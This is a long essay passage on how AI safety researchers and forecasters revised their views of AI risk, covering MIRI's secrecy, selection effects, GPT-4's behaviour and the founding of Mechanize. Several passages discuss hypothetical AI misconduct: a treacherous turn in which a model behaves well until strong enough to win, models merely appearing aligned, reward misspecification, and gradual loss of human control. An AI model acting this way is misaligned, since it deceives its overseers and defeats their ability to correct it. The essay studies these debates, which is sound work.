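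Taylor recalls that in early 2017 a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI would arrive within five to 15 years. MIRI's leaders also came to expect it sooner, and the institute became very secretive. Researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on, in case someone had to reveal that their project was secret. An executive would put people with similar projects in touch. Taylor doubted the short forecasts, and people made considerable efforts to change her mind. One told her that to hold her view she must think she was better at judging how to reason than Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. (Taylor later added that Yudkowsky would reject that way of arguing.)

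She also wanted to write a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, but people discouraged her because they thought a real conversation about the subject would make AI come sooner. This worry protected the short forecasts from criticism, since doubters couldn't see all the reasons for them and would seem reckless if they published a rival estimate.

Taylor uses the term "rarity narratives" for stories in which a group is special and others can't do what it does. People around MIRI said they were actually trying to solve the problem and other researchers weren't. She argues that such stories can make a group insular and lead its members to attempt, or pretend to attempt, more than they can do. She doesn't think they are always false, because small groups such as the early quantum physicists have changed history. She also didn't regret choosing MIRI.

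Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, replied in the comments. Soares believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but recognised some of the conversations and felt misunderstood. For example, Taylor had described a plan to save the world using nanotechnology. Soares said the plan had been the best concrete idea, held without much confidence, and that "we" had meant humanity rather than MIRI. Taylor answered that she had offered the plan only as an example, and she added a link to Soares's reply to her account. They did not discuss the rules on secrecy.

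Two years before that account, Taylor had argued more generally that incentives were distorting forecasts of when AI would arrive. Taylor called the result a scam, but did not think that most of the people involved were consciously lying. People who promise quick results attract more money. The founder of the Human Brain Project, which received €1.3 billion from the European Union, had predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. Fear of a rival also attracts money. In the 1980s Japan's Fifth Generation project frightened the United States into spending more on AI, and when it fizzled out, some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to win government support. Critics, meanwhile, suffer for speaking out. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in 1965, colleagues at MIT didn't dare to be seen having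 lunch with him.

Several readers therefore thought "scam" was the wrong word for honest but biased reasoning. Others pointed to opposing incentives. Many AI researchers feared that hype would lead to another collapse of funding, and one commenter described long timelines as the dominant and more respectable view in the field. On secrecy, a commenter observed that the reasons for thinking a subject is dangerous to discuss may themselves be dangerous to share, so an honest person may be unable to justify their silence. Another suggested that such a person could still publish their forecast and say how much of it depended on reasons they wouldn't share. This would have met part of Taylor's complaint with little downside, because outsiders could have checked the forecast later.

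### How the arguments get selected

In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere explained why he distrusted estimates such as an 80 percent chance of doom by 2070. He put the chance at about 10 percent and still thought the risk important. His distrust was partly because many of the original arguments were about systems quite unlike modern deep learning, and he couldn't tell which worries still applied. He also worried about a selection effect, in which the cases one sees are not typical of all cases.

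A small, intelligent community had spent years building the case for AI risk, and no comparable community had spent as long on the case against. People who think the idea is nonsense usually move on without developing their objections. A fair-minded reader comparing the two sides would therefore find the case for AI risk much stronger, even if the undeveloped objections were good. Sempere compared this to Christian theology, where it had taken him a while to see why Aquinas's arguments for God fail. One of his fellow forecasters noted, however, that defenders of evolution had also built up large collections of replies to creationists, and the defenders were right.

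Sempere cited an argument that shows how this can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose the case for some claim has five steps, and 80 percent of people accept each step, independently of the others. Only 33 percent accept all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so two thirds of people reject the claim. They object to different steps, so someone defending the claim keeps hearing unusual objections, each to a step that four out of five people find convincing. The people who finish reading the case mostly agree with the claim, because the others had little reason to continue.

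One forecasting tournament came close to testing this. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, debated existential risk with specialists who were worried about it, and were not persuaded. In a follow-up, some of the more sceptical superforecasters spent many more hours on AI safety arguments and still barely changed their minds. The follow-up is weaker evidence because its organisers picked people for their scepticism, but the original group was closer to a random sample of superforecasters. Either the arguments are less persuasive than they seem to people in the field, or superforecasters are stubborn about questions on which nobody has a track record.

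Sempere also distrusted the social setting. He had noticed that people often raise their estimates after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the field is based. He thought that taking people away from their normal lives makes them more receptive to strange ideas, whether or not the ideas are true. In November 2025 he still complained that some people badly want particular AI threat models to be right and "kind of bend evidence to fit their notions".

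Some readers replied that the rest of society pushes harder in the opposite direction. AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction, and people may need time among others who take it seriously before they can weigh it fairly. They also pointed out that every widespread claim benefits from some selection, and that the field was old enough for anyone to look up the main objections and judge them. That last point is a fair answer for someone with months to spare, as Nielsen had, but everyone else has to rely partly on what other people think, which makes Sempere's worry harder for them to dismiss.

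### What the origin of a belief can show

The main objection to all these accounts is that explaining why someone holds a belief does not show that the belief is false. Assuming that it does is the genetic fallacy. The person who wanted cosmic significance would have wanted it just as much if AI really were about to kill everyone.

Six years after the debate over Taylor's forecasting argument, a commenter who had taken part wrote that they had badly underestimated AI's practical importance. They said the people promoting AI in 2019, "whatever their incentives", had been right that others were underrating it. Taylor may have described those incentives accurately, but they were a poor basis for predicting what would happen.

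An explanation of this kind can still remove evidence for a belief. In probability theory, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by the chance of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. If a local EA group would be full of worried people whether or not the risk is real, that ratio is close to 1, so learning that one's friends are worried should barely change the odds. Someone who had counted their friends' worry as strong evidence should stop counting it, which may lower their estimate a good deal, and judge the risk on their other evidence.

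Going from 80 percent, the kind of estimate Sempere distrusted, to his own 10 percent divides the odds by 36, which is a large but believable correction. Going from 10 percent to 10⁻⁵⁰ divides them by about 10⁴⁹. Nobody can justify a correction that large by discovering that they were flattered, misled by words and bad with zeros. They would need arguments about AI itself, which readers asked for in the comments.

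Motives can also explain disbelief. The Finnish data scientist remained unconvinced of the risk, although she listed many reasons for wanting to believe in it. Believing would have given her an important problem, admirable colleagues, available funding and a use for skills she already had. But she also had reasons for not wanting to believe, since if the risk were real, nearly everyone who had taught her about AI would have been wrong. If she had discounted the motives on only one side, she would have biased her judgment toward the other.

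Knowing where a belief came from is perhaps most useful for deciding what to check next. Someone who suspects that the language made an argument persuasive can restate it in plainer terms, as the course's designer did, and someone who suspects that the best objections haven't been written can try to get them written. One of Sempere's fellow forecasters guessed that people who dismiss AI risk would give fairly weak reasons if pressed today, but might have a much more competitive case if somebody could make them work on it for years.

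## Changing one's mind because language models behaved better than expected

Some people became less worried about AI because language models behaved better than they had expected. Much of the older writing on alignment was about machines that would pursue a badly specified goal to the letter and do terrible damage. Then in 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which mostly did what people meant. People who had taken the older writing seriously had to decide how this affected their views.

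Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, thought the better-than-expected behavior of language models called for a real change of view. In a late 2023 LessWrong comment, he wrote that when he joined the site's alignment discussions in 2019, he had the impression that people held fairly firm views about what would go wrong before superintelligence arrived, and would revise them if the evidence went against them. He found it "shocking and disorienting" that many had since forgotten those views or played them down.

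Barnett was responding to the researcher Alex Turner. In *How do you feel about LessWrong these days?*, a thread for feedback on the site, Turner had complained that people rarely bet on existential risk from AI or make numerical predictions about it. Turner didn't think it was a coincidence that so many standard ideas about alignment lead to no predictions that anyone can test before AI is taking off.

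### The robot and the vase

Barnett's main example was a 2019 blog post by two alignment researchers, Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, which he considered typical of its time. They imagined a household robot asked to clean. Engineers train such a robot by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores what happens and the robot learns to get high scores, regardless of anything the function leaves out. If the function gives points for a clean floor and nobody thought to mention vases, the robot loses no points for smashing a vase on the shortest route to the dirt. People forget to mention vases because they take it for granted that vases should stay intact, and they take too many such things for granted to list them all.

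Shah and Krasheninnikov made clear that the fault was in the robot's goal, so even a robot that worked reliably everywhere, including in unfamiliar surroundings, would break things.

As a test, Barnett then imagined someone building a robot between 2024 and 2029 that cleans a room well and in a reasonable time without breaking any vases, respects basic moral norms, and lets its owner switch it off at any time. He thought anyone who had believed the 2019 post should then acknowledge that engineers had solved a substantial part of the problem. He expected many people on LessWrong, perhaps most, to say instead that they had always thought this part would be easy and had only worried about AI far beyond human level.

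If they said the robot was only a stepping stone to harder problems, he would quote the researchers' own statement that specifying such goals can be challenging. If they said they had never agreed with Shah, he would ask whether they had objected at the time. If they said the problem had always been minor, he would ask why so many alignment researchers had written posts trying to solve it. He thought some of these defences bordered on gaslighting. But he didn't claim that alignment was solved, and he still expected it to be hard to make AI behave well in conditions unlike its training.

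GPT-4 can't clean a room, but Barnett counted it as the same kind of evidence because it usually understood what users wanted and did it. A MIRI staff member objected that the institute had never expected AI to be too stupid to understand people. In one of the seven papers that set out MIRI's first research agenda, its researchers had warned that software smart enough to understand language might still act on a mistaken version of what its programmers intended. Barnett agreed that MIRI had expected AI to understand, but said it had also expected trouble getting AI to act on what it understood, and GPT-4 usually did. The wording of the warning favours Barnett, since GPT-4 clearly understands language, but the paper as a whole was about AI smarter than people, which GPT-4 was not.

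### What the others remembered

Shah had come to AI safety in late 2017, having read almost nothing about it. At first he thought the task was to construct a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that an AI can choose the best one. He also thought that leaving out even one thing people value might ruin the result. "In hindsight this was clearly wrong," he wrote in reply to Barnett. He had also doubted that ordinary deep learning would lead to human-level AI. In June 2018, OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, astonished him with how well it worked and how simple its methods were. He spent months trying to understand why, and by about mid-2019 his views were close to those he held in 2023.

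Shah was therefore losing confidence in the vase problem at around the time he was publishing on it. He continued some projects partly because he likes to finish what he starts, and partly because he had a PhD thesis to write. He also warned against reading too much into machine learning conference papers, whose authors couldn't always give their real reasons. He had heard second-hand of a reviewer who thought a paper was technically solid but wanted to reject it because it was motivated by the safety of human-level AI, which the reviewer didn't believe in. The 2019 post is thus a poor guide to what Shah thought, and readers at the time couldn't have known that, which supports Barnett's complaint.

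By January 2020 Shah was openly optimistic. In *AN #80*, an issue of his newsletter on alignment, he wrote that people would foresee problems and solve them, because nobody wants to build unaligned AI. He had changed his mind years before GPT-4, and he stayed in the field.

Paul Christiano, who had paid for rmoehn's nine months of research, remembered expecting good behaviour all along. He wrote that between 2014 and 2020 he had repeatedly predicted that AI would be good at judging which actions people would approve of long before it could cause a catastrophe. By 2017 he expected RLHF to work well with language models, though he acknowledged that his research choices and discussions at OpenAI showed this more clearly than anything he published. His main worries were that AI might later propose plans too clever for people to evaluate, or that it might behave well while weak and turn on people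 once it was strong enough to win, which Nick Bostrom had called a treacherous turn.

Christiano did admit one large mistake. He had expected the most capable systems to resemble AlphaZero and AlphaStar, DeepMind's game-playing programs. Most of the computing power would go to reinforcement learning that rewarded long-term results, which he feared would make models much more capable and also harder to align. But the language models of 2023 had needed relatively little reinforcement learning.

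He could check his memory against forecasts he had shared in autumn 2018 about transformative AI, which roughly means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He had given a 7.5 percent chance that it would arrive by 2028 through short-horizon reinforcement learning, in which people, or tests that take few resources to run, judge stretches of work shorter than 5,000 words. He had given another 7.5 percent chance that models would be smart enough by 2028 but would need five to ten more years of engineering to have that effect. In total, he had put 15 percent on something like the path AI seemed to be following in 2023, which he thought was more than almost anyone in machine learning would have given it.

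Numbers written down in 2018 are better evidence than a memory from 2023, even though Christiano chose which ones to report. He had also been hopeful in interviews. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he says he wasn't made very pessimistic by the argument that AI will depart from its makers' intentions as humans departed from evolution's "goal" of reproduction, because he thought people could breed animals somewhat smarter than humans that were still friendly and docile.

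Barnett conceded that Christiano's old views looked better than most and that his own description of alignment researchers had been too broad. He added that Christiano's reasons for optimism had never spread on LessWrong as widely as the arguments for pessimism. Christiano shared some of Barnett's frustration. He thought Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had not really acknowledged how different 2023 looked from what his writing would lead readers to expect, especially in how early AI had become useful for research.

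Wei Dai, another long-standing writer on AI risk, offered evidence from the time. He quoted a comment warning that a method for stopping robots from breaking vases might help with housecleaning robots but probably not with superintelligence, and that a large body of such research could even make matters worse. He also pointed to Dai and Kokotajlo's *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, a list he had created, in which the vase problem was part of one of the 30 items.

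Barnett thought this was weak evidence. Asking for methods that will work on superintelligence is different from predicting that a well-behaved cleaning robot will be easy to build. He remembered many people asking for such methods but very few making that prediction. He also noted that the item came third on the list. Its position and the length of the list are weak evidence, because Dai didn't rank the items and some of them overlap.

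One commenter who still defended MIRI's older writing admitted they had been surprised. They had assumed that an AI couldn't become as intelligent as GPT-4 without pursuing goals of its own, and that it would develop those goals before it understood much about its own situation. GPT-4 seemed to understand a fair amount about its situation but to have hardly any goals. The commenter remained worried because they expected people to build goal-seeking AI eventually, and said the danger depended heavily on whether this happened. Barnett replied that people could build helpful assistants instead and use them for alignment research.

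### How far an estimate should move

How much GPT-4 should have changed someone's mind depends on what they believed beforehand. In an invented example, someone assigns a 30 percent probability to the view that the danger appears early, in models at or below human level, 30 percent to the view that it appears only beyond human level, and 40 percent to the view that there is no serious danger. This puts the total risk at 60 percent. If the first view is right, models like GPT-4 have only a 20 percent chance of behaving well. If either of the others is right, the chance is 90 percent.

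When the models behave well, this person should multiply each probability by the matching chance, then divide each product by the sum of all the products, 0.69.

| View | Before | Chance of well-behaved models | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger shows early | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Danger shows only beyond human level | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| No serious danger | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

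The total risk falls from 60 percent to about 48 percent. Someone else might start at 60 percent but put all of it on danger that appears only beyond human level. Good behaviour is equally likely whether or not that danger is real, so their estimate stays at 60 percent. If they had put all 60 percent on danger that appears early, their estimate would have dropped to 25 percent.

People who held the second view before the models arrived can therefore see the same models and honestly leave their estimate unchanged. Barnett suspected that many had held something closer to the first view and switched afterwards, which would keep their estimate high without good reason. People argued for so long over old blog posts because only what was written at the time can show whether they switched.

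Another way to check is to ask how people would have reacted if GPT-4 had behaved badly. Anyone who would have been alarmed has to be somewhat reassured that it behaved well. One reader thought Barnett had misunderstood the older argument, but granted for this reason that GPT-4's common sense had to count for something, because people would have reacted if it had lacked any. In the example, bad behaviour would have raised the first person's estimate to about 87 percent. It wouldn't have changed the estimate of the person who held only the second view, since bad behaviour would have been equally unlikely with or without a later danger.

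The comfort is limited, though, because the first person's probability of danger beyond human level has risen from 30 to 39 percent and now makes up about four fifths of the remaining risk. More good behaviour from models at the same level would do little to reduce that probability.

Barnett thought that even people who held only the second view should change their minds a little. If a method works surprisingly well up to human level, it probably works well in general, so anyone who expected it to fail later should be somewhat surprised that it has lasted this long. Lowering their 0.9 to 0.6 would take them from 60 percent to 50 percent. He also argued that people could use many copies of a well-behaved AI to help align the next one, making a later danger easier to avoid.

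In another discussion, a commenter answered with a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom predicted that AI would get safer as it got smarter, up to some point, and more dangerous after that. Barnett replied that this would matter only if today's models were pretending to be good, and he saw no sign of it. But one of Bostrom's examples involves no pretence. In it, an AI that wants to make its sponsor happy does so in ordinary ways until it is clever enough to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain. If that is a realistic danger, we should expect good behaviour now, and the 0.9 was right.

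Barnett made his own prediction, as he had wanted others to do. He expected AI to become gradually better at acting independently over the following four years, while remaining about as willing to accept correction.

### Changing one's mind and staying

*Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* gives a more personal account. Its author had picked up the case for AI risk from Yudkowsky's essays and from living with alignment researchers for a few months. About ten years after *Superintelligence* came out, the author read it to see the whole argument, and became less worried. Most of the ideas were familiar, but the author now noticed how many of them depended on one kind of machine, which has a fixed goal from the moment it starts running and pursues that goal ruthlessly.

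In his discussion of AI that writes software, Bostrom imagined a programmer giving the AI a formal criterion of success, which the AI might meet in some disastrous way, such as turning the planet into paperclips. By the time the author read this, people were describing programs to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in ordinary English and getting roughly what they meant.

The author also drew on Anthropic's research into how language models work, which had found that very small models learn to check whether the current text has appeared before and, if so, to continue it in the same way. This is nothing like searching through possible actions for the one with the most value. The author didn't think it proved that large models have no hidden goals. But when Bostrom was writing, people could hardly imagine a general intelligence that worked without such a search, and now they can. The author thought many very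 high estimates of doom came from that earlier difficulty in imagining alternatives.

The author had avoided this conclusion for months, working hard to find reasons why language models must be extremely dangerous. They did this partly to avoid embarrassment and partly for fear of losing status among rationalists, as people in the community around LessWrong call themselves. Letting the estimate fall felt "a little bit like I was leaving a religion". But they lost little status in the end and kept working on AI safety, hoping to be a more motivated and convincing researcher. They also suspected that wishful thinking and a taste for disagreement had influenced their new view. Their account includes the doubt and some of the distress that Barbour found in stories of lost faith, but not the departure from the community.

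In the discussion of *Another argument against maximizer-centric alignment*, one reader objected that language models are good evidence only against the claim that powerful AI needs an explicit goal when it is first switched on. Without one, the reader argued, it might still behave roughly as if it were maximising something. Another reader thought it mattered a great deal when an AI gets its goal, because an AI whose goal is fixed from the start can't learn what people value as it goes along.

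Turner, whose complaint had prompted Barnett to respond, began to change his mind before ChatGPT. He had spent four years and thousands of hours studying optimal policies, the ways of acting that earn the most reward. In mid-2022 he read in a paper that "agents are trained to maximize reward", asked himself what evidence there was for this, and could think of almost none. Developers use reward to adjust a model during training, but that doesn't mean the trained model has reward as its goal. He says it took him about ten minutes to see this.

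He then questioned his own alternative, shard theory, which he had helped to develop. It holds that training gives an AI many separate motivations that become active in different situations. In early 2023 an experiment seemed to contradict the theory, and Turner went for a walk to consider whether the whole theory was wrong. When he came back, he discovered that he had plotted the data incorrectly and that the result matched his prediction. He deserves credit for taking the bad result seriously, but most people look harder for mistakes in results they dislike, so one such episode is weak support for the theory.

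Turner applied the same standard to the older arguments. He reasoned that if a single unified goal were the simplest way for a system to do well in training, it should already show up in large networks trained on many tasks. He thought it hadn't, and offered to bet on further experiments.

Quintin Pope, another developer of shard theory, disputed the comparison between AI training and evolution. Yudkowsky expects training to align AI even less well than evolution aligned humans with reproduction. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope replies that evolution could influence human minds only indirectly, through genes that shape how people learn, whereas AI developers adjust the whole system directly and can penalise it for behaving badly. Pope and Nora Belrose, a researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI, later argued that AI is easy to control, partly for this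 reason. Their argument is about how training works, so it doesn't depend on whether either of them once believed the opposite. It is also easier to challenge than a personal story, because critics can check whether developers notice the bad behaviour they are supposed to penalise.

### Other reasons, and a change in the other direction

A lower estimate of AI risk doesn't always mean that someone was impressed by the models. In *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, Young (2025) says his estimate fell from about 5 percent to 1 percent in a couple of years. He wrote the post in half an hour and described it as a matter of vibes. He noted that training on human text seems to align AI with human wishes better than one might expect, but he listed this as uncertain because slightly bad training, such as on code with errors, can make a model misbehave in many other ways, and because future systems may learn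 mainly by reinforcement learning.

Most of Young's reasons for optimism were about society. AI revenue seemed likely to spread across many companies, so that none would outgrow the governments that regulate it. The public was coming to dislike AI, and expected dates for human-level AI seemed to be moving later, which would give regulators more time. A survey of such accounts that recorded only his two numbers would miss nearly all of these reasons.

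Sarah Constantin moved in the other direction. In April 2023 she explained that she wasn't worried about AI killing everyone, mostly because she thought machine learning was not on track to acquire whatever makes human intelligence special. In *Rethinking AI*, she withdraws that argument and says she now expects the industry to eventually create minds that are fully intelligent in every sense that people are.

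Constantin says she had "seriously underrated the AI industry". She had assumed that unusual research would ruin a researcher's career and that training robots with AI was too expensive for anyone to fund. Then Figure AI raised $675 million to build robots, and Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, co-founded a company to build human-level AI. She concluded that she had thought too much about how lazy and conventional individuals are, because the groups that are neither tend to win when building the most powerful technology would earn them a fortune.

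Losing her main argument didn't make her afraid. She still sympathises more with AI developers than with activists who want regulation, and she hasn't decided what to expect once human-level AI exists. She also still thinks that current models can't robustly seek goals and that an AI couldn't master the physical world without experiments. Among other things, she wants to study whether developers and customers are already selecting for safe AI, which is close to Barnett's argument.

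Constantin stayed calm after giving up her best reason for being calm, while the author who felt they were leaving a religion stayed pessimistic for months after starting to doubt their best reason for pessimism. People's level of worry seems to change more slowly than their arguments, whether those arguments become more or less worrying.

### What GPT-4's good behaviour leaves open

Barnett's argument was about whether models do what users ask. The lack of a catastrophe doesn't prove the further claim that alignment works, because a model that isn't capable of causing one won't cause one even if it is misaligned.

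The invented example also assumed that people can tell good behaviour from bad. They observe only that models appear to behave well, and a badly aligned model is more likely to appear to behave well than to do so. If the chance of appearing to behave well is 0.5 on the first view, instead of 0.2, the total risk falls from 60 percent to about 54 percent, a drop half as large as the original.

Training methods have changed too. Christiano admitted that he had overrated reinforcement learning, but wrote that it still scared him and might well become more important. About a year later, a commenter asked whether he had been less wrong than he thought, since developers were using much more reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through problems step by step. The models that reassured Barnett had learned mostly from human text, so their good behaviour is weaker evidence about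 models trained with more reinforcement learning. Turner observed that training a model with reward doesn't necessarily make it want reward, which is some comfort but leaves open what the model would want instead.

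## Moving to work that makes AI more capable

Matthew Barnett lowered his estimate of the risk, and in April 2025 he helped found Mechanize, a company meant to speed up the automation of work. His co-founders, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, had been his colleagues at Epoch AI, a non-profit that took money from AI safety funders. Many people on the EA Forum were unhappy about the move, and some thought the three had betrayed the field that had paid them.

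Epoch's staff study how fast AI is progressing and why. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, calls Epoch an industry watchdog and says Besiroglu co-founded it in 2022. Open Philanthropy, a large AI safety funder now called Coefficient Giving, supported it, and Epoch asked EA Forum readers for donations in early 2023. But some of its money came from the companies it studied, including OpenAI, which paid for one of its benchmarks, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing models.

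It was never obvious whether Epoch was an AI safety organisation, because people who want to slow AI down and people who want to build it can use the same forecasts. Jaime Sevilla, its director, pointed out that two well-known warnings about fast progress, *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, relied heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagreed with both. Sevilla had started Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and he became more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. By 2025 he supported faster development on balance, but he stayed at Epoch because he thought its work did more good than a job at a leading AI company would.

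In *Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), the three founders announced that they would build simulated workplaces where AI agents could learn whole jobs by reinforcement learning. Current models were unreliable and couldn't carry out long plans, which the founders hoped to fix with better training data and tests. They noted that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, called the potential market "absurdly large", and wanted to automate all of this work as soon as possible.

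They have defended this with three claims: AI is less dangerous than people in AI safety believe, faster progress will bring enormous benefits, and trying to slow it would achieve little. Any of these could be true without the others.

### How dangerous the founders think AI is

Barnett's doubts began with the good behaviour of language models, but he also thinks it more likely than not that no single AI will ever be strong enough to take over the world. He argues, too, that judging an action is usually easier than coming up with it, so people should be able to tell when an AI slightly smarter than themselves is behaving unethically, and correct it in training. They could then use that AI to help align a smarter one, and so on.

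One reader replied that researchers had already tried something like this with existing models, using a chain in which each model supervised a slightly stronger one. This helped with chess puzzles, but not with training the models that score a chatbot's answers. The reader thought a chain might still work if every model in it was well aligned and could reason carefully about what people would want, but that assumes much of what Barnett was trying to show.

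Barnett puts the chance that all intelligent life goes extinct this century at about 1 percent. This figure excludes cases where AI replaces humanity, because the AI would itself be intelligent life, so it isn't an estimate of existential risk. He has written that the death of every human would be "a devastating tragedy", but not an astronomical one, since a civilisation of AIs could have lives as valuable as ours. If so, the argument some effective altruists make for safety work, based on the huge number of future people, is much weaker, because somebody would be there to enjoy the future whether or not humans survived.

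This view is less unusual within EA than the reaction to it suggests. In a recent survey of effective altruists, about 22 percent agreed that most of the expected value of the future lies in the experiences of digital or other non-biological minds, and about 47 percent disagreed. Among those who rated AI risk a top priority, 37 percent agreed and 30 percent disagreed. Still, someone who expects digital minds to matter enormously can want to take great care over which ones people build. One of Barnett's critics argued roughly this, saying that even if AIs may inherit the future, we should want time to learn which designs produce peaceful and cooperative ones.

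In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in Mechanize, Besiroglu and Erdil argued against expecting an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI. Besiroglu compared the term to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Steam power mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance, and he expected AI to transform the economy in the same piecemeal way. If he is right, people will have more time to notice and correct problems, but they could still lose control gradually, which worries Sevilla more than a violent takeover does.

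### What a delay would cost

Barnett's main argument for speed is that people alive today would get medical and economic benefits sooner, without any predictable long-term harm big enough to outweigh them. Sevilla said he "selfishly" cared about himself, his friends and his family, and that for some of his older relatives it might matter a lot whether explosive growth came in 10 years or 20. Some readers were disappointed, since effective altruists are supposed to care about strangers. Others replied that hardly anyone in EA expects people to love other people's parents as much as their own.

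A rough calculation shows how much this argument depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, so that a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. Extinction would kill 8 billion people. Even if future generations count for nothing, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by 8 billion). Someone who thinks a year of extra safety research would achieve that should want the delay, while someone who cares just as much about the sick and the old but thinks it would achieve a tenth of that should not.

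Sevilla considered a much longer delay of 100 years. He said he would refuse it if it cut the chance of AI being bad for the world from 15 percent to 1 percent, though he would seriously consider it for a hundredfold cut. His refusal makes sense for people alive now, since nearly all of them would die before the wait ended, but the wait seems well worth it for people not yet born. Sevilla and his critics could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about waiting, because they differ on how much future people count.

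Full automation might also leave many people worse off. In remarks to TechCrunch that Dyos quotes, Besiroglu said wages would rise because people would be more valuable in roles that AI can't perform. This is hard to reconcile with a plan to automate everything, which would leave no such roles if it succeeded. He added that people also have income from rents, dividends and welfare. Some people do now, but if nobody needed human labour, everyone else would depend on the goodwill of whoever owns the machines or runs the government. One forum commenter thought full automation would remove the main reason the powerful trade with people instead of taking what they have.

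### Whether anyone could slow it down

The founders made their third claim in the essay *The future of AI is already written*. They argued that humanity tends to develop the same technologies in much the same order whatever anyone intends, so choosing to build tools that assist workers instead of agents that replace them would make no lasting difference.

Drago, a co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, treats this as an excuse in *Technocalvinism* and thinks people can steer technology by developing its safer or more useful parts sooner. Another critic, on LessWrong, accepted that separate societies often converge on similar inventions but doubted that this proves much. Rare events have sometimes changed history, and a delay of a few centuries, though short on the scale of human civilisation, is very long for anyone living through it.

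*Water Above the Ocean*, a LessWrong essay, is more awkward for the founders because its author largely shares their determinism and is more worried as a result. The author argues that if technology will make workers unnecessary whatever anyone does, citizens will have to trust in the kindness of their rulers or in the power of people who no longer do any valuable work, and thinks neither is reliable.

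The claim that automation is inevitable is also hard to reconcile with the claim about its benefits. If nobody can change when automation arrives, Mechanize can't bring its benefits forward either. The founders can avoid the contradiction by saying that people can't control which technologies arrive but have some control over when. This is reasonable, and would explain why they want automation "as soon as possible". But then their opponents could also delay it, and whether they should depends on the arguments about danger and benefit. The inevitability claim is therefore a decent reply to someone who hopes to prevent automation for good, but a weak one to someone who wants ten more years to prepare.

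### What the founders expect now

Erdil's forecasts have changed, though he still expects slower progress than many people in AI safety do. While at Epoch, he debated Barnett in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* about when AI would push US economic growth above 5 percent a year. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median as 2055 to 2060 and Barnett's as 2035 to 2040. The two founded a company together despite disagreeing by about 20 years on when its project would succeed.

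In the April 2025 interview, Erdil expected AI to be able to do every remote job by about 2045, and Besiroglu expected it roughly five years sooner. Besiroglu reasoned that AI had gained one big new ability, such as playing complex games or using language, for about every thousandfold increase in the computing power used for training. He thought there was room for only another thousand- to ten-thousandfold increase before the cost became a sizeable share of world output. At the old rate, that would yield about one more big ability, and he thought several might be missing, including acting independently over long periods. This helps to explain why people with long forecasts would start a company to speed things up, since somebody has to design training that supplies the missing abilities if more computing power won't do so by itself.

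Both men proposed playing an unfamiliar video game as a test. Erdil thought AI was still very far from being able to play an ordinary new game from the online shop Steam. Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if an AI finished such a game without having seen it in training.

By November 2026, Erdil expected that within the next year AI would be able to beat any game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He gave these forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Erdil's median for full automation was now 2040. He also gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that within three years AI would improve itself fast enough to make perhaps ten years of progress in six months, using only the computing power already available. Kokotajlo put this chance above 50 percent.

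The move from 2045 to 2040 may understate the change, because the 2045 date covered only remote work. But the 10 to 20 percent matters more, because many people would consider a one in ten chance of something so disruptive a strong reason for caution. According to Patel, the two men agreed that the situation calls for a sensible plan, perhaps including a global treaty. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. That is a weaker claim than saying a pause would achieve nothing, and he could still support one later.

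The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* describes the company's early plan to simulate ordinary computer work, starting with software development. By 2026 software had become its main business. 智东西, a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Mechanize makes training environments in which coding agents add features, fix bugs and deploy applications, and that developers use the results to train and evaluate models. In one of its tests, released in May 2026, an agent has 24 hours to write from scratch a working emulator of the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console.

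凤凰网's *谷歌可能以超15亿美元价格收购AI编码代理公司Mechanize* (2026) reports that Mechanize raised $9.1 million earlier in 2026 at a $500 million valuation. In August, Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with the company, which had about 35 staff according to Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026). Google wanted to hire some of its staff and license its technology without buying the company outright. 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reports that the hiring deal was complete by September and that Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August. Erdil also works there.

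This weakens one early defence of the company. In 2025 an investor in Mechanize wrote on the EA Forum that economically useful AI worried him far less than the "geniuses in a data center" the leading companies wanted to build. The founders had also said they were betting on ordinary work. But software skill is a large part of what an AI needs for AI research, and at least two of the founders now work for one of the leading companies. Barnett instead argued that he doubted automating software would bring extraordinary gains beyond software's share of wages, and that even if it did set off an intelligence explosion, he would still expect speeding up AI to be good for the world.

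### "Sellout and traitor"

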